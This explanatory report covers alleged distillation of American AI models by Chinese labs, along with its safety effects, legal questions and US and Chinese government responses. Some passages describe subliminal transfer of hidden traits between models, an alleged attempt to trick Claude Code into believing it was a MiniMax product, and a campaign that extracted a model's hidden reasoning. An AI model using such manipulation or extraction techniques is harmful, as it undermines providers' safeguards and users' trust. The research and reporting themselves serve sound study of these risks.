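According to Moonshot's figures, the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score below that of V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because the test is Moonshot's own and the company didn't publish the version without the cuts. The scores also measure what K3.1 Pro can do, not how often it refuses, so they don't show that it has better refusals than K3.

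The episode still suggests that developers who distil can care about safeguards. Moonshot, which American companies and officials had repeatedly accused of distillation, deliberately gave up some performance and published how much it lost. It may have had other motives, since the Chinese government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

### Can hidden traits pass to a student?

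Some experiments suggest that a teacher model can pass on traits that don't appear in the text it generates. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains a typical version, in which researchers instruct a teacher to be obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and train a student on the results. The student becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although the lists don't mention animals.

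If this happened in commercial distillation, a student model could pick up its teacher's flaws without the lab being able to find them in the data. It might also pick up some of the teacher's caution. But the original experiments with numbers worked mainly when the teacher and student were trained from the same base model.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation for this depends on a shared starting point. Let Δ*T* be the change in parameters that turned the base model into the teacher, and Δ*S* the student's change after one small step of training on the teacher's output. Under certain conditions:

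$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \geq 0$$

The student doesn't move away from the teacher, and usually moves slightly towards it, whatever the training text is about. There is no reason to expect this if the two models were pre-trained separately, because the same parameter can do completely different jobs in each.

Several later experiments support this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers from a Qwen model to an OLMo model and vice versa, and found no transfer. The OLMo model named cats in 1.5% of its answers before training on numbers from the cat-loving Qwen model, and in 1.7% afterward.

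*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that abilities can pass this way too. The researchers took a teacher that could count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy and trained a student from the same base on its answers to unrelated questions. The student improved on its original 26.6% but stayed far below the teacher. A student from a different base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% without the training.

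But the limit isn't absolute. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. The student built on the same Qwen base named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, pre-training text, size or architecture. It also found the effect without LoRA, the small add-ons that the earlier paper had given as the cause.

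Hidden preferences may pass from one model family to another more easily through ordinary language than through lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues found such transfer even after filtering the text. This matters because a lab distilling Astra would train on its prose and code, not on numbers.

Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro on its own K3, which doesn't share a base with Astra or Claude, so the strongest form of subliminal learning doesn't apply to the reported distillation. A weaker form remains possible, but passing on a slight preference for an animal is very different from passing on a working set of safeguards, and none of these experiments shows an American model's refusals passing to a Chinese one. Models do share a base when a company distils its own models, or when someone trains Kimi's published weights on another Kimi model's text.

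### Is distillation to blame for weak safeguards?

The main reply to Anthropic is that each developer chooses its own safeguards, whatever it trained on. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling the same model, but their models differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted a jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was possibly more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. These differences would be hard to explain if distillation determined how safe a model was.

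Chinese developers can also train restrictions into their models when they want to. CAISI found in 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, a difference that is unlikely to be accidental. If Anthropic interpreted its requests correctly, DeepSeek used Claude to help build such restrictions.

The American company Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce early post-training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune. It still took responsibility for Inkling's safety itself. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that, before publishing the weights, the company assessed whether they would add serious risk beyond that of existing open models. Moonshot allows others to build on its weights, so this wasn't unauthorised distillation, but a model learns from text in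 the same way with or without permission.

The reply goes too far if it means that distillation has no effect on safety. Training on harmless answers can weaken a model's refusals, so a lab that distils has to test for the damage and repair it. Other kinds of post-training can do similar damage, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found that distillation preserved some good behaviour better than they did. To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher could train one copy of a model on Claude's answers and another on equally good answers written by people, give both the same safety training, and compare their refusals.

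Distillation may affect safety more by helping open models catch up sooner. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert calls it a blessing that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do, and notes that earlier alarms over GPT-2 and GPT-4 faded. For hacking, the delay in 2026 was shorter. Five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If distillation brought GLM-5.3's release forward by even a month or two, defenders had that much less time to find and fix such flaws before attackers could download a comparable model.

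## Is it illegal, and how have governments responded?

Distillation is legal in itself, but a lab that trains a competing model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's outputs breaks the provider's terms. The people who run the lab's accounts may also commit a crime if they use false identities or stolen payment cards. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued a Chinese lab over distillation, so the main legal arguments remain untested in court. The US government has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot by name, but its binding measures have mostly concerned chips.

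### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to AsiaOne. Anthropic's terms prohibit training a competing system without its permission. To win damages for a breach, OpenAI would have to show that the lab agreed to the terms, trained a competing model on the outputs, and caused a loss by doing so.

The first difficulty is showing that the lab agreed to OpenAI's terms, because a contract binds only the parties to it. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller accepted the terms, and the lab may never have dealt with OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that the reseller acted for the lab or that the lab knowingly encouraged the breach. For either argument, OpenAI would need evidence about private dealings between two businesses that may both be in China.

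The loss is also hard to prove. OpenAI sold the answers, so it would have to show that customers left for Kimi because of what Kimi learned from Astra. Moonshot could argue that they switched because of its own reinforcement learning.

Even a successful lawsuit might achieve little. OpenAI could win by default in California if Moonshot didn't appear in court, but the United States and China have no treaty for enforcing each other's court judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced American ones only occasionally. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, so OpenAI might never see Moonshot's training records. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce because both countries have joined the New York Convention, which covers such awards, but Moonshot would need to have agreed to arbitrate.

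Moonshot could become easier to pursue in court as it expands abroad. In September it was negotiating for Microsoft, Amazon or Google to host Kimi and share the revenue. If one of them did, an American court could order that company to pay Moonshot's share to a successful claimant.

### Other grounds for a case

Copyright looks like the weakest of the other options. The claimant must own a copyright in the text that the lab copied, and American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so probably nobody owns the copyright in Astra's solution to a mathematics problem. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer. Copyright also doesn't protect the method in an answer, which is mostly what a lab wants.

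The lack of copyright could also weaken the contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data, partly because X was trying to use its terms of service to control posts in which it held no copyright. OpenAI could reply that Astra's answers, unlike those posts, were never public.

Trade-secret law is a much better fit for Astra's hidden reasoning than for its ordinary answers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that the company took reasonable steps to protect it, and that someone obtained it by improper means, such as misrepresentation. OpenAI sells Astra's answers to almost anyone, so they are hardly secret, but it withholds the full reasoning. On the facts OpenAI has disclosed, its case would be stronger against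 whoever ran the July extraction campaign than against a lab that bought a million answers. The defendant would probably argue that it had reverse-engineered the model, which the Act allows. The court would have to decide whether prompting a model to output its hidden reasoning counts as reverse engineering.

American prosecutors have brought more traditional AI trade-secret cases. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An employee taking confidential files is very different from a customer saving a model's replies, as in distillation.

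Whether the lab broke computer-fraud law depends on how it gained access to the model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation, but in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to see information doesn't break the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. That reasoning would probably protect someone who opened a genuine account and trained a model on the replies. It would help much less if the person used a false identity or came back after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses.

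Outsiders don't know how DeepSeek and Moonshot accessed Astra, so they can't judge whether anyone committed computer fraud. Even if someone did, prosecutors would still have to identify who ran the accounts, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are "likely not enough" against coordinated, state-linked extraction. That seems right for labs based in China. A reseller with servers or bank accounts in the United States would be easier to pursue in court, and a case against one could produce evidence about its customers.

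The government can impose export controls without going to court. Ordinary controls on software and technology don't fit distillation well, because the lab receives text rather than the model's weights, and few answers about repairing a program would count as restricted technology. But the Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. The department needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests.

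Such a listing does not necessarily prevent distillation. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025 for helping China's military modernisation, but American agencies allege that the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

### What US officials have alleged

The White House made its first formal accusation on 23 April 2026. In a memo, Michael Kratsios blamed entities "principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He argued that the copied abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting the practice. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the State Department then told its diplomats, in a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to raise the matter with foreign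 governments.

Kratsios made a more specific claim on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his post on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that let it switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. In the same post, he accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, such as making smaller and more efficient models.

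According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had trained its models on Nvidia's GB300 servers, either newly acquired or accessed through Thailand. This may be the more serious claim legally, because supplying restricted chips without a licence breaks American export law whatever the buyer does with them, while nobody has established that distillation breaks any criminal law. DW reported that President Trump threatened around the same time to block American access to Chinese AI.

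The fullest official account is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and FBI published on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development, but they publish no measurements to support this. They also accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

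The agencies list the models that each company supposedly distilled, so outsiders can check some of the details. They say DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month later, and GPT-5, which came out in August. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. That still can't explain why the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after the stated period had ended.

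The agencies allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They also list GPT-oss-20b as a source, but OpenAI published that open-weight model under a licence allowing others to build on it, so using its outputs would not have been unauthorised.

These problems suggest that the agencies assembled the lists loosely, and are a reason to see the underlying evidence before relying on any single entry. They don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's separate disclosures partly support.

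The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. According to AsiaOne, in the documents that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

### Bills, sanctions and chip rules

The bill aimed most directly at distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its stated purpose in the official text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), is to prevent foreign adversaries from extracting "key technical features" of closed-source American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

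Under the bill, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would publish a list of attackers and report to Congress 30 days after the assessment. Officials would then vote on adding the companies to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their American assets. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment would be due on 30 June, so it could hardly affect the next generation of Chinese models.

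Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the president's discretion because a threat that the government can withdraw gives Chinese labs a reason to stop. It also values the required assessment, since most of the public evidence comes from the companies that say they were copied. But an asset freeze could also affect American businesses by interrupting payments and hosting, and it would raise hard questions for companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models.

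The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that its definition of model extraction is too broad and relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms themselves, so a private company could change its terms to widen the range of conduct that exposes a foreign competitor to sanctions.

Other proposals would restrict government use of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate provision that would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. The ban would also cover models "substantially derived" from those companies' models, including by distillation. It might apply to Thinking Machines' Inkling, an American model trained partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, depending on how officials interpreted "substantially".

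A separate bipartisan bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One of its sponsors argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

Companies also want to know what they may tell one another about distillation. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they shared, according to Just Security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that antitrust law shouldn't prevent them from sharing information about cyberattacks. A similar statement about distillation would take the government almost no effort, and would make it easier for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to trace a lab that moves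 from one company's models to another's.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department acted on chips rather than distillation. Its rule is meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The annual defence bill may add more chip restrictions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another.

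Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching the bills to it is a much safer route into law than a separate vote. Faisal describes all three as chip bills, so the distillation bill doesn't seem to be among them.

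| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Identifies companies that extract American models' abilities and allows sanctions on them | Approved by a House committee in April; apparently not yet passed by the House |
| Entity List action over distillation | Restricts supplies of American technology to a lab | None by mid-October, and apparently none since |
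| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Bars the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and their derivatives | In the Senate's version; final text expected within days |
| Bill for NIST guidance | Helps companies defend against distillation | Made public on 22 October |
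| Commerce rule on remote access to chips | Requires licences for Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips abroad | In force since 19 November |
| Three chip-export bills | Block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, among other limits | Cleared for inclusion in the defence bill |

On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the theft bill and the government to sanction the labs. Both may have delayed partly because the companies' own defences seemed to be working. According to Zhou, comments by White House adviser David Sacks in October suggested that such defences could make immediate government intervention less necessary.

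### China's answer

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander" and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

The Commerce Ministry gave a longer reply on 27 July, after Kratsios's post about K3. In CSET's translation, a spokesperson said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. The ministry also promised to take all necessary measures against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

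The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them. But the 37 days between Fable's launch and K3's left time for some post-training.

Chinese officials reportedly took a softer line in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but said it was open to acting where the conduct did amount to theft. China's internet regulator didn't respond to Reuters' questions.

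The two governments may therefore agree on more than their public statements suggest. Both accept distillation as a technique and say they oppose theft. They disagree about whether it is theft to train a model on a competitor's answers when the competitor's terms forbid it, and American law is unclear on this point.

The companies themselves have said little beyond Moonshot's denial in July over K3.

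### Reactions to the Astra report

The Astra report drew little specific public reaction. No American or Chinese official appears to have confirmed or denied it, and the later American measures don't depend on it. News coverage mostly treated it as part of a dispute that was already months old. Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, called distillation a "flashpoint" between leading AI companies, while RYT9 presented the story as a sign of growing rivalry between the United States and China.

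Researchers had little to examine. SCSP updated its web page on Chinese distillation the day after the report, but the page's main figures still came from Anthropic's accusations about Claude. SCSP describes those figures as the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

### Are American companies applying a double standard?

American AI companies trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. As CyberScoop notes, they collected much of it by crawling the open web, and critics argue in several lawsuits that they took it almost entirely without consent or payment. Anthropic, which has published the most detailed accusations of distillation, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

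The companies' usual legal defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In the authors' case, the judge accepted that training a model on books was fair use but did not excuse keeping pirated copies. This defence also helps distillers. If a developer may train on a novel without the novelist's consent, it is difficult to argue that training on Astra's answers is wrong simply because OpenAI didn't consent, especially when nobody is likely to own a copyright in those answers.

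A stronger reply is that the labs broke specific rules to get the text. SCSP argues that the "key distinction is authorization" and objects to deception and to getting around access controls. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is clearly different from reading a public web page. But websites have rules too, and Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had taken users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms and kept sending its crawlers after saying it had stopped. If these claims, which Anthropic disputed, are true, Anthropic did something close to what it accuses Chinese labs of doing.

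The other half of the charge is that American companies build on Chinese models. Hsiao gives prominent examples, and the Chinese ministry pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. The American reply to this half is much better, because those startups are using weights that the Chinese developers chose to publish. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none, and any company that did so under a licence that allowed it did nothing wrong.

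The charge would probably count for little in court. A defendant can sometimes defeat a claim by showing that the claimant behaved badly, but judges generally require the bad behaviour to concern the same dispute. How OpenAI gathered web pages years ago has little to do with who opened an Astra account in September. The charge matters more to Congress, which has to decide whether taking text against its provider's wishes should lead to sanctions. A general rule would be awkward for American developers, because website owners could ask for the same protection from them.
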